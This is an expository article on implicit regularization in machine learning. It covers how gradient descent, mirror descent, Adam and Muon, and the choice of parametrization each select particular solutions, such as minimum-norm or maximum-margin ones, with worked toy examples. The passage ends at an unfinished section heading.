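# Implicit Regularization: How Training Selects One Solution Among Many

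## Why training has many solutions to choose from

A machine learning model with more adjustable numbers than training examples can usually fit its training data in infinitely many ways. Each training run ends at only one of these fits, and the fits that different runs reach tend to share properties, such as small weights. Implicit regularization is any such tendency that comes from how people train the model rather than from a penalty they added. It matters because two models that fit the same data equally well can give very different answers on new data.

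### One equation with two unknowns

Training adjusts a model's numbers, its *parameters*, until the outputs match a set of examples. The *training loss* is a single number that measures how badly they match, and training tries to make it small. Take a model with just two parameters, x1 and x2, which multiplies the two entries of an input by x1 and x2 and adds the results. Give it one training example, with input (1, 2) and correct output 5. A perfect fit then requires

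x1 + 2·x2 = 5.

A common loss is half the squared error, L = ½(x1 + 2·x2 − 5)². It equals zero along a straight line that passes through (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5) and extends to distant points such as (101, −48). This line is the *set of minima*, meaning all parameter settings at which the loss is lowest. Because the minimum is zero, every point on the line is also an *interpolating solution*, one that fits every training example exactly.

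These points all have the same loss, but they can give different outputs on a new input. On the input (1, 0) the model's output is x1, so the four solutions above give 5, 1, 0 and 101. *Generalization* is how well a trained model does on data outside its training set, and here it depends entirely on where along the line training ends.

One way to choose among the solutions is to state a preference explicitly. A *norm* measures the size of a vector, and the Euclidean norm, √(x1² + x2²), is ordinary distance from the origin. Adding the penalty (λ/2)(x1² + x2²) to the loss, with λ > 0, leaves only one minimum, at 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2). With λ = 1 that is roughly (0.83, 1.67), which no longer fits the example exactly. As λ shrinks toward zero, the minimum approaches (1, 2), the point on the line closest to the origin. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the same limit for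 any system of linear equations that has a solution. Adding a penalty or a constraint in this way is *explicit regularization*, and this version is called ridge regression.

### Where gradient descent ends

Now drop the penalty and just train. *Gradient descent* repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the direction opposite to the gradient. The gradient of L is

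(x1 + 2·x2 − 5)·(1, 2).

The first factor is the current error, which is a single number, and the second never changes. Every step therefore moves forward or backward along the direction (1, 2), wherever it starts in the plane. No step has a component along (2, −1), the direction in which the set of minima runs.

Gradient descent starts at a point called the *initialization*, here (0, 0), and we use a step size of 0.1. The error is −5, so the first step adds 0.5·(1, 2) and reaches (0.5, 1). The error there is −2.5, the next step reaches (0.75, 1.5), and each later step halves the error. The steps converge to (1, 2), which has the smallest norm on the line, about 2.24. This is the same point we found with the vanishing penalty, but gradient descent reaches it without a penalty. A step size of 0.2 would reach (1, 2) in one step, while any step size above 0.4 overshoots by more each time and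 never converges. *Gradient flow*, the continuous-time limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, follows the same ray to the same point.

The initialization changes the endpoint. From (3, 0) the error is −2, and moving along (1, 2) meets the line at (3.4, 0.8). This is the interpolating solution closest to (3, 0), but its norm is about 3.49, so gradient descent has not minimized the norm. When the start is the origin, the closest solution is also the one with the smallest norm. The start (3, 0) is the sum of (0.6, 1.2), which lies along (1, 2), and (2.4, −1.2), which lies along (2, −1). Training replaces the first piece with (1, 2) and leaves the second unchanged.

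The solution also depends on the optimization method. Steepest coordinate descent changes one parameter at a time, always the one in which the loss is steepest. In this example the slope in x2 is always twice the slope in x1, so from (0, 0) every step changes x2 and the run ends at (0, 2.5). That point has a larger Euclidean norm than (1, 2), but it has the smallest ℓ1 norm (|x1| + |x2|) on the line, 2.5 compared with 3 for (1, 2). *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues, 2017) describes the general pattern: gradient descent is steepest descent with respect to the Euclidean norm, and coordinate descent is steepest descent with respect to the ℓ1 norm.

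Different training methods can reach different solutions when there are fewer examples than parameters, but not when the data allow only one solution. Suppose we add a second example with input (1, −1) and output 2. The lines x1 + 2·x2 = 5 and x1 − x2 = 2 cross only at (3, 1), and the summed squared error is now *strictly convex*, which means that its graph lies strictly below the straight line joining any two of its points. Such a function cannot have two minima, because the point halfway between them would be lower still. Gradient descent from (0, 0), gradient descent from (3, 0) and coordinate descent therefore all end at (3, 1) if they converge, and differ only in how long they take.

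### The general least-squares case

The two-parameter result holds for any number of parameters, and the proof is short. Put the inputs of the examples into a matrix A, one row per example, and the correct outputs into a vector b, so that a perfect fit means Ax = b. (In the running example A is the single row (1, 2) and b is 5.) Assume that at least one perfect fit exists. With the loss ½‖Ax − b‖² and step size η, gradient descent makes the update

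x(k+1) = x(k) − η·Aᵀ(A·x(k) − b).

Whatever vector Aᵀ multiplies, the result is a weighted sum of the rows of A. Each step is therefore a weighted sum of the training inputs, and so is the total displacement from the start. The iterates never leave the start plus the span of the data. If they converge to an interpolating solution x*, two things hold for some vector c:

A·x* = b and x* − x(0) = Aᵀc.

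The endpoint x* also solves a problem that involves no training, which is to find the point nearest to x(0) among all x with Ax = b. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, a solution must satisfy the constraint Ax = b and the stationarity condition x − x(0) + Aᵀμ = 0 for some vector of multipliers μ. The endpoint x* satisfies both, with μ = −c. Because squared distance is convex and the constraints are linear, these conditions are also sufficient, so x* solves the problem. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) make this argument in *Deep learning* for a start at zero, where the nearest solution is the one with the smallest norm.

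Pythagoras' theorem shows that x* is the perfect fit closest to the starting point x(0). Every perfect fit has the form x* + z with Az = 0, so z is perpendicular to every row of A and hence to the displacement x* − x(0) = Aᵀc. Then ‖x* + z − x(0)‖² = ‖x* − x(0)‖² + ‖z‖², which is larger than ‖x* − x(0)‖² unless z is zero.

The proof assumes that the iterates converge. Sutherland (2023) shows in the lecture notes *Implicit Regularization* that they do whenever η is below 2/σ², where σ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. In the running example σ² = 5, which gives the earlier limit of 0.4.

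The argument also holds for stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses only part of the data. A step that uses one example moves along one row of A and so stays in the span, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) point out in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. The argument can fail with other kinds of noise. Sutherland notes that if noise moves the parameters in a direction that doesn't affect the model's outputs on the training data, the change remains unless later noise happens to cancel it, because the gradient has no component in that direction.

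### Where the idea came from

The oldest version comes from the study of inverse problems, which recover a cause from indirect and noisy measurements, such as a sharp image from a blurred one. Many of these problems are ill-posed, meaning that tiny errors in the measurement produce huge errors in the answer. *Landweber iteration*, a method from the 1950s, is gradient descent on the squared error, and *Iterative regularization for low complexity regularizers* (2022) dates the study of gradient descent's implicit regularization to that decade. *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025) explains that the user has to stop the iteration early on noisy ill-posed problems. The stopping time then regularizes the solution, as a penalty would.

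Boosting provided a second example in the 1990s. AdaBoost, the first practical boosting algorithm, combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, and users noticed that its test error often did not rise even after very many rounds. The suggested reason was the *margin*, roughly the distance from the decision boundary to the closest training example once the classifier's size is fixed. AdaBoost tends to keep enlarging margins after its training error reaches zero. Telgarsky (2013), in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, later proved that shrinking AdaBoost's steps by a fixed small constant brings it close to the largest possible margin, although its loss has no explicit margin term. However, *On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost* (2012) repeats an earlier complaint from a researcher whose own algorithm produced uniformly larger margins than AdaBoost but was less accurate.

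For neural networks, the starting point was Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained networks with a single hidden layer on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), adding more and more hidden units without explicit regularization. They also altered the usual classification loss slightly so that it could reach zero, since the ordinary version only approaches zero as the weights grow without limit. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training set perfectly, yet test error kept falling as more were added. Classical theory predicts that it should rise, because the extra units add freedom without improving the fit.

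The researchers tested whether wider networks do better simply because they can represent the true rule better. They trained a very small network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10), relabelled all the data to match its predictions, and repeated the experiment on subsets of 2,000 training images. A network of that size could now represent the rule exactly, so extra width could not improve the representation. Test error still kept falling as width increased beyond what was needed to fit the training data perfectly, even when they replaced five percent of the labels with random ones.

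Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that the optimization steered training toward solutions of low "complexity", in some sense they could not yet specify, and that the vast majority of minima in a large network would overfit badly. Their experiments show that the number of parameters did not control generalization, but they are weaker evidence that the optimizer did. Conjugate gradient descent, a quite different method run on the full training set, gave almost identical results, which is also what one would expect if the architecture were responsible. The researchers also did not measure what share of the minima generalize badly.

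Two years later Zhang and colleagues made the puzzle harder to ignore. They took standard image networks, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained again without changing anything else. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, gave these results with all explicit regularization off:

| Training labels | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
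|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

With ten classes, guessing scores 10%, and on random labels no method could do better. The network can evidently memorize anything, so limits on what it can represent do not explain why it does well on the true labels. Explicit penalties do not explain it either, since adding weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) and random cropping of the images raised test accuracy only to 89.05%. Bad interpolating solutions exist, and anyone can build one by training a model to fit the true training labels together with wrong labels on the test images. Neither the loss nor the size of the model explains why ordinary training does not end at such a solution.

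### The definition and its main caution

*Implicit regularization* is the tendency of training to end at some solutions rather than others because of how training is done, not because of an added penalty. How training is done includes the method, the initialization and, in Zhao's definition, the way the model is written in terms of its parameters. Many papers call the same thing *implicit bias*. The exact results are mostly about simple cases like the one above. According to *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026), much of the existing work treats shallow or linear networks trained by gradient flow or full-batch gradient descent, which is not what practitioners run.

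The solution that training selects need not predict well on new inputs. Suppose that in the running example the correct output is always five times the first entry of the input, so the true parameters are (5, 0). On the new input (1, 0), the correct output is 5. The minimum-norm solution gives 1, while the run that started at (3, 0) gives 3.4, which is closer. If the true parameters are instead (1, 2), the correct output is 1 and the ranking reverses. The proof that gradient descent from the origin finds the minimum-norm solution holds in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which parameters are the true ones.

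Zhang and colleagues computed the minimum-norm fit to MNIST directly and got a test error of 1.2%, with a norm of about 220. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the error fell to 0.6% and the norm rose to about 390. This shows that the size of the norm is a poor predictor of test error. It does not show that a larger-norm solution would have been better for either the raw or the preprocessed images, because the two norms come from different descriptions of the data. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a more general problem. Classical learning theory has theorems that tie good generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of models. Calling one selected solution "simple" because its norm is small suggests that it has the same theoretical support, but no such theorem ties the small norm of a single solution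 to good generalization.

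## The view that training solves a second, unstated problem

On an underdetermined least-squares problem, gradient descent from the origin converges to the solution with the smallest norm, although the loss has no term for the norm. We call the loss, together with the method and initialization used to minimize it, the *training problem*. According to a popular view, every training problem has an *auxiliary problem*, which is to minimize a second function, the *regularizer*, over the minima of the loss, and training ends at the auxiliary problem's solution. In the least-squares example, we can take the norm as the regularizer.

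The view is informative only if we can write down the regularizer before seeing the data. Otherwise, we could wait until a run ends and choose the squared distance to its endpoint, which is always smallest at that endpoint. A *data-independent regularizer*, such as the Euclidean norm, has the same formula whatever the training data. The best evidence for the view is a set of theorems that give such a formula.

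### Mirror descent

Gradient descent measures the size of its steps with the Euclidean norm. *Mirror descent* allows other measures. It uses a *potential* ψ, a smooth and strictly convex function of the parameters, and applies the gradient step to ∇ψ(x) instead of to x:

∇ψ(x(k+1)) = ∇ψ(x(k)) − η·∇L(x(k)).

If ψ(x) = ½‖x‖², then ∇ψ(x) = x and the update is ordinary gradient descent. Another common choice is the entropy potential, the sum of xi·log xi − xi over all parameters, which requires positive parameters. Its gradient has entries log xi. Each step subtracts from these logarithms, which multiplies each parameter by a positive factor.

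Every potential has its own notion of distance, the *Bregman divergence*

D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ∇ψ(y)·(x − y).

The Bregman divergence D(x, y) is the gap at x between ψ and its tangent at y. It is zero when x = y and positive otherwise. D(x, y) and D(y, x) can differ. For ψ(x) = ½‖x‖², the divergence is half the squared distance between x and y.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that if mirror descent converges to an interpolating solution x* of Ax = b, then x* has the smallest divergence D(x, x(0)) from the start among all interpolating solutions. As in the proof for gradient descent, the steps add up to a weighted sum of the rows of A, so for some vector c,

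∇ψ(x*) − ∇ψ(x(0)) = Aᵀc.

Now let z be any other interpolating solution. Writing out the definition of D on both sides confirms the identity

D(z, x(0)) = D(z, x*) + D(x*, x(0)) + (∇ψ(x*) − ∇ψ(x(0)))·(z − x*).

The last term equals c·(Az − Ax*), which is zero because Az and Ax* both equal b. So z is D(z, x*) further from the start than x* is. This is Pythagoras' theorem again, with the divergence in place of squared distance.

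If training starts at the minimum of ψ, where ∇ψ is zero, then D(x, x(0)) equals ψ(x) minus a constant, so training selects the interpolating solution that minimizes ψ. This regularizer doesn't depend on the data, because neither A nor b appears in ψ. Choosing a different potential gives a different regularizer.

In the earlier example, x1 + 2·x2 = 5, mirror descent with the entropy potential starts at (1, 1), the potential's minimum. The logarithms of the parameters move in the direction (1, 2), so the endpoint has the form (q, q²), and solving q + 2q² = 5 gives about (1.351, 1.825). Gradient descent from the same start ends at (1.4, 1.8). The endpoints are much farther apart when both methods start near zero. From (0.01, 0.01), gradient descent ends at about (1.00, 2.00) and mirror descent at about (0.16, 2.42).

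The result holds for any step sizes that let the run converge to an interpolating solution, for mini-batches, and for any loss that is lowest only when the output is exactly right. Momentum (adding part of the previous step to the current one) also doesn't change the endpoint if it acts on ∇ψ(x) and the run starts at the minimum of ψ. If momentum acts on x directly, the endpoint depends on the momentum settings.

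*Natural gradient descent* multiplies the gradient by the inverse of ψ's matrix of second derivatives. With infinitesimal steps it follows the same path as mirror descent, but finite steps take it off that path, so it can reach a different solution. In the example, one step of size 0.1 from (1, 1) leads to (1.2, 1.4), and following the continuous path from there ends at about (1.367, 1.817) instead of (1.351, 1.825).

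The view fails more seriously for *steepest descent* with respect to a norm, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size in that norm. Gunasekar and colleagues found that it does not generally end at the interpolating solution closest to the start in the same norm, although coordinate descent did so on the example. They fitted two examples, with inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0) and outputs 1 and 10, by steepest descent in the ℓ4/3 norm (the sum of |xi|^(4/3), raised to the power 3/4). The endpoint changed with the step size, and even in the limit of infinitesimal steps it was not the solution with the smallest ℓ4/3 norm. Coordinate descent can also miss the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm on other data. So for squared loss, knowing the optimizer's norm is not enough to identify the regularizer.

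### Classification, where the loss has no minimum

A linear classifier with weights w labels an input x by the sign of w·x. Suppose each training example has a label y of +1 or −1, and the data are *linearly separable*, meaning that some w classifies every example correctly. Two common losses are the exponential loss, which sums exp(−y·(w·x)) over the examples, and the logistic loss, which sums log(1 + exp(−y·(w·x))). Once w classifies every example correctly, scaling w up always lowers either loss. During training, the loss therefore approaches zero but never reaches it, and the weights grow without limit.

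Hence there is no endpoint to describe, but there may be a limiting direction, and the direction alone determines the predicted labels. The margin now has an exact form: the smallest value of y·(w·x) over the training examples, divided by the norm of w. The maximum-margin classifier solves this auxiliary problem:

minimize ‖w‖² subject to y·(w·x) ≥ 1 for every example.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to its direction. If ŵ is the solution, then for any separable data, any start and any small enough step size,

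w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) grows at most like log log t and stays bounded for almost all datasets.

The exponential loss weights examples very unevenly. The negative gradient is a sum of the vectors y·x, each with weight exp(−y·(w·x)). Suppose w has grown until one example has y·(w·x) = 10 and another has 20. The first then counts about 22,000 times as much as the second. In the limit, only the examples closest to the decision boundary contribute, so w points along a sum of those examples with nonnegative coefficients. This is the stationarity condition of the auxiliary problem, and because that problem is convex, the condition is enough to identify its solution.

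The margin converges very slowly. After t steps, the gap between the current margin and the best one shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Halving the gap means doubling log t, which requires squaring the number of steps. A run that has taken a thousand steps must reach a million to halve its gap and a trillion to halve it again, and by then the loss has fallen by a factor of about a billion.

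The starting point does not affect the limiting direction, unlike in least squares, because the weights grow past any finite starting point. But getting close to that direction can take a very large number of steps. With a single positive example at (1, 2), a start at (10, 0) and steps of size 1, gradient descent moves along (1, 2), the maximum-margin direction, from the first step. It still needs about 2 × 10²⁵ steps to reach (20, 20), where the weights point along (1, 1) rather than (1, 2).

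Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). From epoch 50 to epoch 4,000, the classification error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The linear theory predicts that loss can rise while error falls, because each remaining mistake adds more to the loss as the weights grow. Someone who watched only the held-out loss would have stopped too early. However, the held-out error had already reached 9.1% by epoch 400, when the training error was 0.07%, so the remaining 3,600 epochs lowered it by only 0.2 percentage points. The theorem also doesn't cover this network, except in special cases such as training one layer while the rest behaves linearly.

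The maximum margin is appealing because classical theorems bound a classifier's test error in terms of its margin. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) presents the argument that gradient flow finds a large margin and that a large margin implies good generalization.

### One margin for each norm

For separable data, steepest descent does what one would have hoped for in regression. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that with the exponential loss and small enough steps it reaches the maximum margin in its own norm, from any start. A version with infinitesimal steps takes only a few lines. Let γ be the best margin achievable in the chosen norm, and let u be a vector of norm 1 that achieves it. Moving along u lowers the exponential loss L at a rate of at least γL, since each example's term shrinks at a rate of at least γ times itself. Steepest descent lowers the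 loss at least that fast, so after it has traveled a total distance S,

log L ≤ log L(0) − γS.

The loss is at least as large as its largest term, so the smallest value of y·(w·x) is at least γS − log L(0). The norm of w is at most ‖w(0)‖ + S. The margin is therefore at least

(γS − log L(0)) / (S + ‖w(0)‖),

which tends to γ as S grows.

The same inequality explains the slow rate. The gap shrinks like 1/S, and because gradient descent's steps shrink along with the gradient, S grows only like log t. Optimizers that set the length of each step independently of the gradient's size move much further. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) lists gaps of order 1/√t for normalized gradient descent with decaying steps, 1/t with constant steps and 1/t² with a particular form of momentum.

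A single positive example at (1, 2) is enough to separate three optimizers. All of them start at the origin. The negative gradient is always a positive multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent moves along (1, 2). Coordinate descent changes only the second coordinate and moves along (0, 1). *Sign descent* changes every coordinate by the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves along (1, 1). It is steepest descent in the max-norm, the largest absolute value of any entry. The margins of the three directions are:

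| Method | Direction | Euclidean margin | ℓ1 margin | Max-norm margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 1.5 | 3 |

Each method's classifier has the largest margin in that method's own norm. These classifiers can disagree on new inputs. For (3, −2), sign descent's classifier predicts +1 and the other two predict −1.

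### Adam and Muon

*Adam*, one of the most widely used optimizers in deep learning, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. It moves each parameter in proportion to the first average divided by the sum of the square root of the second and a small stability constant ε, which defaults to 10⁻⁸ in PyTorch. When the gradient changes slowly and ε is negligible, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam behaves much like sign descent. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam with ε = 0 converges to the maximum margin in the max-norm. With suitably decaying step sizes, the gap to the maximum shrinks roughly like t^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many steps. Fan and colleagues proved the corresponding result for classification with more than two classes, at a rate that does not worsen with the number of classes.

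The limit is different for any positive ε. The gradients shrink toward zero during training, and once they are far below ε, the denominator is nearly constant. Adam then becomes gradient descent with a rescaled step and converges to the maximum Euclidean margin. The auxiliary problem Adam solves in the limit therefore depends on whether ε is zero or positive.

*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) works out how long each phase lasts when ε is small. When the step size decays like t^(−a), with a between 1/3 and 1, Adam's steps come to resemble gradient steps after a time of order log(1/ε)^(1/(1−a)), and at that point the classifier still has nearly the best max-norm margin. Getting close to the best Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸ and a = 1/2, the first expression is about 340 without its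 unknown constant, and the second would be 10¹⁶ if the constant in its exponent were 1. The delay is long because the weights are large by then, so turning them takes a lot of movement, and the distance gradient descent covers grows only logarithmically. In this setting, the max-norm describes the classifier that a run of ordinary length produces, even though the theorem about Adam's Euclidean limit is correct.

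The solution Adam selects also depends on batch size. Stochastic gradient descent favors the Euclidean maximum margin at any batch size, but *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports that Adam loses its bias toward the max-norm margin when it uses one example per step. On random Gaussian data, it converged to a different direction, closer to the Euclidean one. For a special family of datasets, the paper proves that it reaches the Euclidean maximum margin exactly.

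*Muon*, a newer optimizer that has attracted attention for training large language models, updates each weight matrix as a whole. In its idealized form, it keeps the gradient matrix's singular vectors and sets every nonzero singular value to 1. This is steepest descent in the *spectral norm*, which is a matrix's largest singular value. Fan and colleagues proved that the version without momentum reaches the maximum spectral-norm margin.

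Computing singular vectors exactly takes a lot of compute, so practical Muon divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm (the Euclidean norm of all its entries) plus a constant ε, then applies a fixed polynomial five times to push the singular values toward 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that these shortcuts change the limit, so practical Muon reaches the maximum Frobenius-norm margin, as gradient descent does. This happens because the whole operation approximately multiplies the gradient by a constant when the gradient is near zero, and the accumulated error stays finite while the weights go to infinity.

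Removing ε does not restore the spectral margin. When the only training example is a positive one, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, gradient descent learns diagonal weights in the ratio 2:1, and idealized Muon learns them in the ratio 1:1. Muon with ε = 0 and one application of the simpler cubic polynomial gives about 1.57:1, which maximizes neither margin. The spectral margin returns if the number of polynomial applications grows logarithmically during training. For the polynomial that Muon actually uses, ε must also vary with the gradient.

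The Frobenius result applies narrowly in practice. For the logistic loss without momentum, the proof requires a step size below 4ε/(R²·u), where R is the largest norm of any example and u is the largest factor by which the polynomials amplify a singular value. With Muon's default settings, ε is 10⁻⁷ and u is at least 485, so for examples of norm 1 the step size must be below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Still, the gradient-like regime begins only when the gradients are much smaller than ε, so the idealized theorem may again describe a run of ordinary length better than the Frobenius result does.

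### Neural networks: a stationary point of the margin problem

Some of this also holds for neural networks that are *homogeneous*, where multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Networks of ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) are homogeneous if they have no additive constants. For homogeneous networks, the auxiliary problem is to minimize the squared norm of all parameters subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every example, where f is the network's output. Zhang, Zou and Cao summarize earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky as showing that gradient descent converges to a point that satisfies the stationarity conditions of this problem. Later papers proved similar results for steepest descent in other norms and for Muon with exact singular vectors.

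A stationary point need not have the largest margin, because the problem is no longer convex. Consider the model f(x) = u1²·x1 + u2²·x2, which is homogeneous, with one positive example at (1, 2). The auxiliary problem is to minimize u1² + u2² subject to u1² + 2·u2² ≥ 1. The point (1, 0) is stationary with objective value 1, but (0, 1/√2) has a value of only ½. A run that starts with u2 = 0 never changes u2 and converges to the worse direction. A random start avoids this failure, but the theorem does not rule out others.

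These results also fall short of a full account of training because the regularizer is the norm of the parameters, while predictions depend on the function the network computes. Soudry and colleagues point out that a nonlinear network can have many equally good maximum-margin solutions, so some further preference must determine which one training finds.

### Changing the parametrization

So far, the regularizer has come from the optimizer. With the optimizer held fixed, it can also come from the model's *parametrization*, the way the model is written in terms of its parameters. For example, we can keep the linear model but write each weight as xi = ui² − vi² and train the u's and v's by gradient flow. The resulting model, a two-layer *diagonal linear network*, can still represent every linear function, so the set of functions that fit the data is unchanged.

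Start all the u's and v's at the same value α > 0, so that every weight starts at zero. Let gi be the derivative of the loss with respect to xi. By the chain rule, ui changes at the rate −2·gi·ui and vi at the rate +2·gi·vi. One grows exponentially as the other shrinks, and at every moment

xi = 2α²·sinh(4si),

where si is the accumulated value of −gi over time. (The function sinh s is half of e^s − e^(−s); it is close to s near zero and grows exponentially further out.) Inverting this gives

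¼·arcsinh(xi / 2α²) = si.

The right-hand side changes at the rate −gi, so this is the continuous-time limit of mirror descent, or *mirror flow*, with a potential whose gradient is the left-hand side. Ordinary gradient flow on u and v is mirror flow on x. The proof for mirror descent then applies unchanged, and training ends at the interpolating solution that minimizes the sum over all weights of

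xi·arcsinh(xi / 2α²) − √(xi² + 4α⁴).

*Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) restates this theorem, including a version with higher powers instead of the squares.

The regularizer contains α, the size of the start. When α is large, every xi/2α² is small, arcsinh is nearly linear, and up to a constant the regularizer is close to a multiple of the squared Euclidean norm. When α is tiny, arcsinh behaves like a logarithm, the term log(1/α²)·|xi| dominates, and the regularizer approaches a multiple of the ℓ1 norm. Woodworth and colleagues described this shift in 2020. On x1 + 2·x2 = 5 the endpoints are:

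| Start α | Endpoint | Euclidean norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.24 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 2.49 | 2.51 |

A large initialization gives the minimum-norm solution, and a tiny one gives almost exactly (0, 2.5), the minimum-ℓ1 solution that coordinate descent also reached. The ℓ1 solution is *sparse*, a term for solutions in which most weights are zero, though here it is only one of the two.

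How small the starting scale α must be depends on the data. In this example, x1 shrinks in proportion to α. If the second input were 1.1 instead of 2, x1 would shrink in proportion to about α^0.18, so making α a thousand times smaller would reduce x1 only by a factor of about 3.5. The ℓ1 norm is the exact regularizer only in the limit α → 0, but a run that starts at α = 0 never moves because its gradients are all zero.

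### Which parametrizations give a mirror flow

Li and colleagues found a general condition in 2022, and Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, build on it. Let x = G(w), so that each entry xi is a function Gi of the trainable parameters w. The parametrization is *commuting* if, for every i and j, moving along the gradient of Gi for some time and then along the gradient of Gj for some time leads to the same point as doing so in the opposite order. In terms of first and second derivatives, this means that

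∇²Gi·∇Gj = ∇²Gj·∇Gi

at every w. If G is commuting and meets some technical conditions, gradient flow on w is mirror flow on x. The potential depends on the parametrization and on the start, but not on the loss.

The condition works because at each moment gradient flow moves w along a mixture of the gradients of the Gi, in proportions that the loss determines. If the order of these movements doesn't matter, the current w depends only on the total movement along each gradient. These totals are the negatives of the accumulated derivatives of the loss with respect to x. So x is a function of the totals, and the inverse of that function is the gradient of the potential.

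With xi = ui² − vi², each weight has its own pair of parameters, so movements in separate pairs commute. More generally, when every Gi = ½·wᵀAiw with Ai symmetric, the commuting condition is AiAj = AjAi for all i and j.

This condition is easy to violate. Let x1 = w1² and x2 = w1·w2, and start at w = (1, 0). Moving along the first gradient until w1 has doubled and then along the second for a time τ leads to (2·cosh τ, 2·sinh τ). The opposite order leads to (2·cosh τ, sinh τ). Since x1 and x2 are two entries of the matrix wwᵀ, the condition already fails for models that multiply matrices. For these models, researchers have had to conjecture a regularizer, the nuclear norm, instead of deriving it from a mirror flow. *Mirrorless Mirror Descent* (2020) notes that the selected solution also has no crisp description when the geometry of the dynamics does not come from a potential.

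### Step size, noise and weight decay

Real training takes finite steps, usually on mini-batches and often with a penalty on the weights. In the model xi = ui² − vi², all three change the product ui·vi. Gradient flow keeps this product at its initial value α², because one factor grows at the same relative rate as the other shrinks. The square root of the product therefore acts as an effective initial scale for each weight, and reducing it equally for all weights moves the regularizer toward the ℓ1 norm.

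A gradient step of size η multiplies ui by 1 − 2η·gi and vi by 1 + 2η·gi, so it multiplies their product by 1 − 4η²·gi². With small steps, the product shrinks slightly at each step, and most for the weights with the largest gradients. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut proved a general version for gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent. They showed that when each weight is a power of a single parameter, gradient descent ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest divergence from a shifted starting point, and that the shift is at most a constant times the largest step size. Earlier results for deep diagonal networks required exponentially small steps.

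The shift does not always promote sparsity. It differs between weights, so the limiting problem is a weighted ℓ1 problem, which may penalize weights with large gradients more heavily. The shift also depends on the whole training path, and therefore on the data. With finite steps, the regularizer is only approximately independent of the data, but the error shrinks in proportion to the step size.

Mini-batch noise keeps the gradients from vanishing, so the shrinking continues for longer. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, study the equivalent model in which each weight is a product u·v. The conserved quantity in this model is the imbalance (u² − v²)/2, and a stochastic step multiplies it by 1 − η²g², where g is the gradient on the current batch. They prove that at a fixed value of the weight,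 sufficiently small noisy steps drive the imbalance to zero. From this they derive a preference for weights near zero, but the derivation assumes that the weight changes much faster than the imbalance. The effect also requires the noise to persist, because the imbalance stops shrinking at an interpolating solution, where every batch gradient is zero.

Weight decay acts more directly. A penalty λ(ui² + vi²) shrinks ui and vi by the same additional factor e^(−2λT) over a time T, whatever the data. Suppose the run on x1 + 2·x2 = 5 starts at α = 1 and the penalty stays on until λT = 1.15, which reduces the effective α to 0.1. If we then switch the penalty off and finish training, the run ends at (0.16, 2.42), compared with (0.92, 2.04) without the penalty. The explicit penalty has permanently changed the implicit one, even though it was switched off before the run ended. Jacobs and colleagues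 proved this lasting effect for commuting parametrizations with a compatible penalty.

They then looked for the effect in larger models, where their assumptions do not strictly hold. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (a small language model) and a vision transformer on ImageNet (a large image collection). In both models, they tracked the ratio of the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) to the Frobenius norm for products of trained matrices. This ratio is low when a few singular values dominate. Stronger weight decay lowered it, as the theory predicts. When they switched the decay off halfway through the vision run, validation accuracy was in some cases more than 1% higher than in runs with constant decay and a similar ratio. This agrees with the lasting effect, but removing a penalty also lets the model fit its data better, which alone could explain some of the gain.

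## When the training problem and the auxiliary problem are compatible

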